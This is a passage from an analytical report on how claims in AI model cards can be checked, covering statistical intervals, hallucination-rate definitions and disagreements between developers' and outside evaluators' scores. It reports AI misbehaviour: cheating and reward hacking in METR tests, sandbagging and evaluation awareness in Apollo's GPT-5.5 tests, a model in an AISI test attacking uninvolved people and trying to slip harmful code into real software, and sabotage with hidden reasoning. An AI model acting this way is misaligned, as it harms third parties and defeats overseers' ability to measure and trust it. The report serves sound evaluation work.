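Leaving the attempts out works only if the remaining ones are representative. METR had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval around its 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

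METR endorsed none of these figures because the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Its tasks were also too short for a model this capable. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The two higher estimates are far above that limit, and so is much of the interval around the lowest one.

The interval of 5 to 40 hours shows how uncertain the estimate is when every detected attempt at cheating counts as a failure. It does not include uncertainty about whether that rule is right, or about cheating that the reviewers missed. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a different harness might have produced different figures.

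Intervals also don't account for mistakes in the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had affected its published measurements. It published the correction and makes its data and analysis code available, so outsiders can check the calculations and try other assumptions.

### What a card should state beside a score

A reader needs enough detail to judge both the sampling error and the choices behind a score. The table combines the recommendations of Miller, OpenAI and NAAIMES to show what a developer might report for an imaginary test.

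| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Size of the test | 500 questions in 100 groups of five, each asked once |
| Score and interval | 80%; 95% confidence interval 74% to 86% for similar new questions |
| Change from the previous model | Up 6 points; paired interval 2 to 10 points |
| System tested | Model version, provider, harness, tools, reasoning setting and safeguards |
| Budget | 200,000 tokens per question; the score had stopped rising |
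| Grading | Automated; agreed with human graders on 96 of 100 sampled answers |
| Cheating | 12 answers marked as failures; the score would be 82.4% if they counted as successes |
| Ability measured | Answering factual questions about a supplied document, not finding the document |

Most of these details cost little to publish, because the testers must already know them. Repeated attempts, larger budgets and human grading are more expensive. France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which results would change a decision, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If a model scores far below a danger threshold, for instance, a larger budget is a better use of money than more questions. More questions would only narrow the interval, while a larger budget might show that the model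 can reach the threshold.

There seems to be no published count of how many 2026 model cards include information about uncertainty. The closest evidence is Reed and colleagues' comparison of three reports from spring 2025, only one of which gave confidence intervals for the virology test. Reuel and colleagues observed in 2026 that existing technical reports present scores without showing readers what is missing.

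Their database flags the gaps and marks cases where two reported scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%. But it applies that threshold to every test, regardless of sampling error. A difference that large could easily be chance on a test with 100 questions, but is much less likely to be chance on one with 10,000.

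## How can a stated limitation be tested?

An outsider can test a stated limitation only if some possible result would contradict it. Many limitations in model cards are too vague for that. For example, "The model may sometimes invent facts" is true whether a model invents one fact in a million answers or one in every two, so no experiment could show it to be wrong, and users can't plan around it.

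### From a vague sentence to a testable claim

A testable version names the model version, the task, the setting, the rate and the date. For an imaginary model, a developer might fill in the details like this:

| Detail | What the developer could write |
|---|---|
| Model version | Model X 2.1, as sold through the API |
| Task | 3,000 short factual questions, with permission to answer "I don't know" |
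| Setting | High reasoning effort, no web search, each question asked once |
| Rate | Wrong answers to 24% of all questions (95% confidence interval 22.5% to 25.5%) |
| Date | Tested on 1 November 2026 |

Another tester can write 1,000 similar questions and put them to the same version of the model. If the model gets 35% of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 38%, and the developer's figure looks too low. The developer could reply that the new questions were harder, so the tester needs to show that they were not. Testers also avoid arguments by deciding in advance which result would count against the claim.

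Evaluators also need a rule for what counts as an invented fact. A wrong year for a real treaty and a court case that never happened are both false, but a lawyer would worry much more about the second. The result can also depend on whether evaluators count claims or responses. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing GPT-5 with earlier models, reports both. For the older model o3, 12.7% of individual claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. So o3 was slightly better by the first count and slightly worse by the second. The gaps are small and may be due to chance, but if a card said only "o3 hallucinates less than GPT-4o", readers could not tell which count it meant.

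### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Artificial Analysis publishes a widely quoted figure that it calls the hallucination rate. The figure comes from a test of factual recall that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. They designed the test to measure what a model knows without tools or supplied documents. The current version has 3,000 questions and puts each to the model once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

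Artificial Analysis (2025) argued at the launch that most tests encourage guessing, because they reward correct answers and don't penalise wrong ones. AA-Omniscience therefore has a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer costs nothing. The hallucination rate is a separate figure, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as follows:

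Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. The rate therefore shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Artificial Analysis reported these rates for leading models in autumn 2026, except for the Claude Fable 5.2 figure, which follows from its other two scores:

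| Model and reasoning effort | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | September | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Late October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | Late October | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | Early December | About 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | Early December | 4% |
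| Gemini 4 Argon, high | Early December | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. Suppose a model answers 60% of all questions correctly, answers 59% of the other 40% wrongly, and declines the rest. It is then wrong on about 24% of all questions and declines about 16%. It answers about 84% of the questions, and about 28% of those answers are wrong. A developer could truthfully publish 59%, 24% or 28% for the same behaviour. The 28% figure is probably the most useful to someone who has an answer and wants to know whether to trust it.

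The denominator of a hallucination rate is easy to get wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article, described the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those can't both be shares of the same total, since they add up to 142%. The 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the net score of 13 that the article also reported. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash is smart, fast and weirdly dishonest* explained the rate correctly for another model, which had a rate of 91% but the highest accuracy of any model tested.

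The same arithmetic explains the Claude Fable 5.2 row. The model led the test in early December with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Its hallucination rate is high partly because the rate is a share of the questions it did not get right, and there were few of those. In a September snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that knows very little can still achieve a low rate by declining almost everything it doesn't know. As *Why language models hallucinate* points out, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors.

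A reader who wants to check a card's warning about invented facts should therefore look at accuracy and the hallucination rate together. Artificial Analysis (2026) did this for GPT-6 Astra, noting that its hallucination rate was much lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's and that its accuracy had not fallen. The test questions are difficult and models answer them from memory, so a person who asks everyday questions with web search on will probably see far fewer errors.

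Scores also depend on the version of the test. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed. The September figures in the table are therefore not strictly comparable with the later ones. The revision might explain part of the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon's two rates, though the different effort settings are another likely reason.

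### Why one success outweighs many failures

A tester can find that a stated error rate is too high or too low. When a model card says that a model can't do a task, one success refutes the claim, but repeated failures show only that the model didn't do the task with the prompts, tools and budget the tester used.

OpenAI avoided part of this problem by limiting its statement about GPT-5.6 and cyberattacks to what happened in testing. That statement would still be true if someone later got GPT-5.6 Sol to complete an attack on a hardened target, but the wider conclusion that the model lacks the ability would be false. An official who reads the card is likely to care about the wider conclusion, so the evidence for it needs closer examination.

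A tester who reports a single success needs to show that the model worked without human help, that the target was as well defended as the developer had in mind, and that the model did not succeed through reward hacking. If the success passes those checks, it disproves the claim, however rare it is. Rarity may still affect how much danger the success implies, which is why OpenAI advises evaluators to report the expected cost per success. If an attempt costs $20 and one in 100 succeeds, an attacker pays about $2,000 on average for a success, which many criminals could afford.

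Even without a better setup, a run of failures leaves room for occasional successes. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, called the rule of three. Suppose a model has a true success rate of p on each attempt. The chance that it fails n times in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest success rate reasonably compatible with n straight failures is the rate p at which that many failures in a row would have a 5% chance of happening. Solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 attempts without a success, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

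The rule also applies to safety failures. If a model gives no harmful answers in 300 trials, its rate of harmful answers could still be near 1%, which would mean up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. A tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to lower that limit to one in 100,000. Readers can learn very little from a report of no failures unless the card also gives the number of trials.

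The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the reader's intended use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300 independent ones. The figure 3/n also accounts only for chance within one setup, not for an attacker who writes a better prompt or buys more computing power.

### Ruling out other explanations

A test result can support or contradict a stated limitation for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. The simplest is that the model refuses some questions. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 virology questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. It scores 50% overall but 71% on the questions it attempted, so a card that reported only the 50% would understate what the model knows. OpenAI recommends that reports give the number of samples affected by refusals. If the developer can supply a version trained without refusals,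 the tester can also rerun the declined questions on it.

A provider's filter sometimes blocks a question before the model can answer. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times and manually reviews any question that fails every time. It reports that blocks by providers do not materially affect its scores.

Contamination usually has the opposite effect. A model that was trained on the answers, or can look them up during the test, may appear to have overcome a weakness it still has. One check is to compare a model's scores on public and private questions, since memorised answers should raise only the public score. When Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models in October 2026, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the average public score was 0.2 points lower than the private one, so there was no sign of widespread memorisation. One or two models could still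 have memorised the public questions without much effect on the average, and the comparison doesn't cover models trained since then.

Broken tasks can make a model appear to have a limitation it doesn't have, such as when the grader requires a detail that the instructions never mentioned. Testers can look for these tasks by having a person attempt them in the same environment, and by reading the transcripts of tasks that every model fails. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, has needed repeated fixes. Version 2.1 corrected the environments and instructions of version 2.0, and version 4.1 kept all 66 tasks of version 4.0 but updated the programs that check the answers. If a developer cites an old score as evidence of a limitation, an outsider should run the model on the corrected version before accepting or disputing it.

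Sandbagging is harder to rule out, because a model that underperforms on purpose may give the same wrong answers as one that lacks the ability. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where high scores supposedly threatened the model's release or knowledge. According to OpenAI, the model scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a related task about strategic deception. But 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs of awareness, compared with none without the threat.

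The scores show that GPT-5.5 did not hold back on these questions, since a model with a perfect score could not have done better. They also provide some evidence that awareness was not the reason, because the overall score would have been lower if the model had missed more than a few of the samples without visible signs of awareness.

But the lack of a sign in the model's written reasoning doesn't prove that the model took the threat seriously. The gap between 52% and 0% suggests that the threat revealed the test to the model. Apollo's result therefore can't show how GPT-5.5 would act if it were convinced that a high score would lead to retraining. It also can't rule out sandbagging on a different test, such as one on dangerous biology, where the testers don't know the right score in advance.

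Apart from sandbagging, evaluation awareness can lead a model to behave well during a test, so that its card reports a lower rate of misconduct than occurs in real use. Evaluators can look for signs of awareness in the model's reasoning if they have access to it, as METR and Apollo have had for OpenAI's models since GPT-5. Comparing the samples that show such signs with the ones that don't may reveal a difference in behaviour, but the method depends on the model writing down what it has noticed.

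AISI describes testing for misalignment as a much harder scientific problem than testing capabilities, because evaluators must find out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, not only whether it can. A model is less likely to recognise a test that resembles ordinary use, and tests that use real conversations resemble it most closely.

### Checking against real use

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release with a method it calls deployment simulation. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. An automated system then labelled the new replies for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The sample came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded conversations with images or audio.

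The results are forecasts of how often the model will break a rule in ordinary use, which is what users and officials usually want to know. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its policy on harassment. A rate that low is hard to measure with a conventional test. A tester who looked at 300 ordinary conversations would have about a 97% chance of seeing no violation. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester would need about 35,000 conversations.

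OpenAI also compared the new model with the old one by running the same simulation for GPT-5.5. It predicted about the same amount of forbidden content overall, with two significant changes:

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden sexual content | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| Forbidden responses about mental health | 0.03% | 0.02% |

At the rates in the first row, a million replies would contain about 700 violations instead of 500. OpenAI judged that this increase did not materially change the model's risk. Both changes are tentative because OpenAI used a lenient threshold, under which up to one in ten comparisons could appear significant by chance when nothing had changed, and did not correct for comparing several categories.

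OpenAI tested the simulation by using it to reproduce GPT-5.5's replies and comparing the resulting rates with those in GPT-5.5's real conversations. The median error across categories was a factor of 1.2. If the simulation gave a rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would put the real rate at about 12 or 8. The errors above the median were mostly in rare categories, where OpenAI attributes most of the difference to noise.

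This check is useful but easier than forecasting, because it measures how well the simulation reproduces a model that people are already using. A new model may change what people ask and how they reply. Only the last reply in the simulation is new, so it can't capture a conversation that would have gone differently with GPT-5.6 Sol from the start. The better test is to compare a forecast made before release with the rate measured afterwards. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, so it could in principle have done this, but it said it had since changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison to be feasible. It said it would prioritize such checks in future cards.

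The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore well supported as simulations, but there is no evidence yet that they predict later traffic accurately. They are still far more testable than most statements in model cards, since each gives a rate for a named model on a defined kind of traffic. But only OpenAI can see that traffic, so an outside evaluator would need access to a sample of later conversations, or to the labels, to check whether the forecast of 8.6 was right. The forecasts also don't cover the smaller GPT-5.6 models or any use outside ChatGPT, including long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

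### Replaying an incident

Some of the worst recent conduct has occurred on long tasks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation on 28 July 2026. Of 122 runs, 10 included actions against people or organisations that had no part in the test, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, the model used deception to try to get harmful code into software that real people maintain. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

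Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the rate for Mythos 5 alone as nine of 43 runs. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had also not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

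The model was taking part in a simulated exercise, so it might have believed that the people it targeted were simulated too. In that case, the conduct would be better evidence about a confusing test than about the model. AISI could not rule this out in August, when it said it was unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

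The explanation can be tested because it implies that the model should attack less when it has good reason to think its targets are real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a closed simulation and reran the model in it. They also asked the model about the scope of the exercise. As in July, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were part of the simulation, but the reasons it gave did not support that conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

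This is strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it sincerely believed the targets were simulated, correcting that belief should have reduced the attacks. But the replay really was a simulation, so Mythos 5 may have disbelieved the statement that the target was real. Its answer to a direct question also may not match whatever guided its actions during the task. Ruling out these possibilities would require a test with real victims, which nobody should run.

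The replay also found similar problems in models from other developers, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5. Newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If a newer model's card cited its lower attack rate, the card would need to include the fact that the cause is unresolved.

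Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was simulated. Otherwise, a human or automated monitor might excuse any misconduct if the model's reasoning included a sentence about simulation. A model's belief that a situation is simulated therefore weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of bad behaviour. Anthropic did not excuse the conduct either; Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company called it severe.

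Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5 in June, a month before the incident, so the card could not have described it. Whether a later finding contradicts an earlier card depends on the card's wording. Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. An unqualified statement that a model rarely acts beyond its instructions would be hard to defend given that figure. A statement limited to ordinary use with safeguards on could still be true, because AISI tested neither. For example, OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 seldom goes beyond what users want applies to coding tasks. A result like AISI's would not refute that finding, but would show users a setting in which they should not rely on it.

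## Do developers' reported scores agree with outside measurements?

Most published scores can't be compared with an outside measurement because only one party has reported a result. When several organisations have scored the same model on the same measure, their results differ by more than 5% of the scale about half the time. In the best-documented cases, the developer and the outside evaluator had tested different things, such as different versions of a model, so a gap doesn't by itself show that the developer exaggerated.

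### Joining 101,955 results

The broadest evidence comes from the database that Reuel and colleagues built for *Evaluation Cards*. On 4 June 2026 it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. These include results from public leaderboards, common testing programs and volunteers.

To make the results comparable, the researchers' software first splits each record into separate scores. One record for OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, contained scores on five tests and an average. The software then matches different names for the same model, test or measure, such as "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Finally, it attaches a description of each test if one exists.

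The researchers checked 200 names of each kind and found that the software had matched 98.3% of models correctly, but only 86.7% of measures and 77.4% of benchmarks. A wrong match can create a false disagreement by comparing two different tests, or hide a real one by treating one test as two. The software also groups dated versions of a model under one name, so two organisations that tested different versions of GPT-4o can appear to disagree about a single model.

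Outsiders who want to repeat a test need to know its settings. Reuel and colleagues checked whether every record gave the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model could produce. For tests of AI agents, they also checked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings.

The database has results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained 0.0%. A temperature that a developer mentioned in a footnote counts as missing if nobody copied it into the database. With so few settings recorded, someone who finds a gap between two scores can rarely work out its cause from the records.

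### How often the scores disagree

Only 1.8% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, or about 900, have results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues flag a disagreement when:

(highest score − lowest score) ÷ (top of scale − bottom of scale) > 0.05

On a percentage scale, that means a gap of more than 5 points. The researchers give two figures for how often this happens:

| What they counted | Total | Disagreements | Share |
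|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark with more than one reporting party | About 900 | About 65 | 7.2% |
| Groups of scores from several organisations for the same model, benchmark and measure | 181 | 94 | 51.9% |

The two figures probably differ because organisations can report results on the same benchmark but use different measures or cover different parts of it. The 181 groups can belong to at most 181 of the 900 pairs, so roughly 700 pairs probably had no comparable scores. The 7.2% figure includes these as pairs without a disagreement. The 51.9% figure excludes them, so it is the better estimate of how often comparable scores differ. The comparable scores are still not a random sample, since evaluators may prefer to retest famous models or surprising results.

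A fixed threshold is useful for finding gaps to investigate, but it can't show whether a gap is real, because it ignores sampling error. It also misses some gaps that matter. On a test with 5,000 questions, a 4-point gap is very unlikely to be chance but gets no flag. A gap between 96% and 99% also gets no flag, although the lower score means four times as many errors. A model with many published scores is more likely to get a flag, because the formula uses only the highest and the lowest.

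It is also unclear how many of the 94 disagreements were between a developer and an outsider. The formal definition in *Evaluation Cards* groups results by whether they came from a developer, an outsider or a collaboration, but one of the paper's examples is a disagreement between two outsiders. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different models. Neither overall figure shows which side reported the higher score, so readers can't tell from them whether developers exaggerate.

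Most MMLU-Pro scores from different organisations seem to agree. At least two organisations have reported results for each of 166 models, and Reuel and colleagues flagged disagreements between organisations for only six, although some of the others may have no shared measure to compare. They found more cases (11) in which the same model's scores differed by more than the threshold under different setups.

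Outside checks are less common for tests of AI agents, where the harness can have a large effect on scores. Developers are the only source for 15.1% of results in that category, compared with 0.8% for safety tests.

### Different versions and budgets

The newest models are no easier to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* and found that developers reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools, levels of reasoning effort or subsets of the tasks. Two disputes from 2025 show how much these differences can matter.

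In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the score was for an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but even an expert could miss it. The software developer Willison overlooked it at first in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* and later added a correction.

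LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental model tended to give longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". The site changed its rules and tested the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models. Both results may have been accurate for the models that people voted on, but the first was a poor guide to how the downloadable model would rank.

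The dispute over OpenAI's o3 was mainly about computing power. When OpenAI unveiled the model in December 2024, it reported a score of more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said o3 achieved this with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computing power to answer. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, published its own result of about 10% on 18 April 2025.

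According to Gülen (2025), Epoch pointed out that OpenAI's published results had also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's own. BusinessGhana describes the 25% as probably an upper bound, from a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI had promoted the higher score, so this was also a case of selective reporting. Chen had contrasted the 25% with scores below 2% for "all offerings out there", which were models that people could already use, although customers could not use the version of o3 that had scored 25%.

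Epoch also had ties to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for the benchmark, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. OpenAI could have trained a model on most of the test, though the released model's score of about 10% is little evidence that it did. Comparing a model's results on the 50 hidden questions with its results on the others would be a more direct check, but an imprecise one, because a model with a 10% success rate would answer only about five of the hidden questions correctly.

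### Different questions and safeguards

Two tests with the same name can also require different things, as in the easier and harder versions of the Virology Capabilities Test that OpenAI and SecureBio gave to o3.

On broader subjects, developers and outside evaluators may be measuring different qualities. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported two tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 600 prompts about elections, half of them harmful requests, Opus responded appropriately 100% of the time and Sonnet 99.8%. On more than 600 prompts about the US midterms, Opus searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 95%. Anthropic concluded that people asking about the midterms were "consistently routed to up-to-date information".

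An outside test in October gave much less favourable results. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study that tested seven chatbots on questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in the October sample were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

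The average combines very different error rates. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The other four chatbots averaged about 7%, assuming every chatbot answered the same number of questions. In one example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

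These results are compatible with Anthropic's figures, which measured whether Claude followed its election policy and whether it searched the web, but not whether its answers were correct. A model can search the web and still repeat an outdated deadline from an old page, so Anthropic's conclusion about up-to-date information went further than its test could support.

Anthropic disputed the outside test on other grounds, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the company's developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). This is plausible, because Anthropic adds instructions to every conversation on its own website and planned to show people with voting questions a banner there for TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Someone using the developer interface would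 not see the banner.

But the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, missing safeguards can't explain most of the errors. A banner also wouldn't correct a wrong deadline in the answer, though it might stop a voter from relying on it. To settle this, the two sides would need to ask the same version of Claude the same questions through both interfaces and publish the answers.

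### A sepsis model before and after outside testing

Developers sometimes report incorrect scores. For example, results for BrowseComp, a test of web research, have been corrected. A score that is correct by the developer's own definition but misleading to users is harder to deal with, and the best-documented example comes from medicine.

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the Becker's Hospital Review article *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would give 0.5.

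In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of only 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

Much of the gap seems to have come from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which they considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by flagging those patients, even though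 the alert comes too late to warn the doctor.

Later studies found that the result also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside estimates of the AUC ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which performance also varied. Epic's original figures may therefore have been reasonable for some hospitals and far too high for others.

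Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients, and it uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. For each health system, they set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

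| Health system | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20.0% |

This time the outside results supported the developer's scores. Epic had found AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Michigan's result was just below that range, and two of the other outside results were above it. The new version also outperformed the original at every site, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

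These results apply only to hospitals that train the model on their own patients, as all four health systems had. Doctors also saw the alerts during the study and may have ordered more tests and antibiotics in response. Because the researchers used those orders to identify sepsis, this could have made the model look more accurate. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect less likely.

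A model with a good AUC can still have serious weaknesses. At the threshold in the table, at least 74% of the patients the model flagged did not develop sepsis. Epic itself advises against relying on predictions from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available. Wong and colleagues tested the model in practice and found that 30% of patients with sepsis at Michigan met the criteria before the model could give a reliable prediction, as the last column shows.

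Wong and colleagues cite a video meeting with Epic staff, not a public document, as their source for the company's AUC figures. By then, hundreds of hospitals were using the new version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

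## Do developers' conclusions about risk stand up to outside review?

Anthropic's overall conclusions about risk have held up better under outside review than its arguments for them. METR reviewed the company's risk documents five times between October 2025 and November 2026, and each time it agreed that the risk was low or very low. But in May 2026 it found one report's evidence inadequate, and in November it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic later corrected the clearest mistake in these documents, a rating in a part that METR had not reviewed.

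### From a score to a conclusion

Developers can't read a conclusion such as "the risk is very low" directly from a test, so they reach it through a series of inferences. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of independent work had become too easy to measure the model's limits, so it surveyed 16 members of staff. From their answers, it concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and inferred that the model could not fully automate AI research. Because Anthropic treats AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, it also inferred that the model could not automate research in those fields. It therefore rated the risk very low.

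Each of these steps needs its own support. For example, even a perfect survey of AI researchers would not show whether AI research is a good indicator for biology.

For each major claim in a risk report, METR asks whether the developer presents the evidence clearly and completely, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself agrees, given everything it knows. It can therefore agree with a claim while finding the argument for it weak. In its first review, METR also assessed the passages that Anthropic planned to remove from the public version. It considered how much the company was removing, whether its stated reasons were sound and outweighed the public's interest in the information, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements.

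### The first two reviews

| Published | Subject | METR's view of the argument | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues | Very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Several supporting claims weak | Very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February risk report | Evidence inadequate | Very low |
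| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August risk report | Methods questioned | Low |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August risk report | Models may have crossed a warning threshold | Low |

The pilot report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted the first claim and mostly accepted the other two. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory reason towards harmful aims "instinctively", without writing the reasoning down, and that Anthropic's tests might not detect this. METR considered this unlikely, and the possibility only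 slightly reduced its confidence in the report's conclusion.

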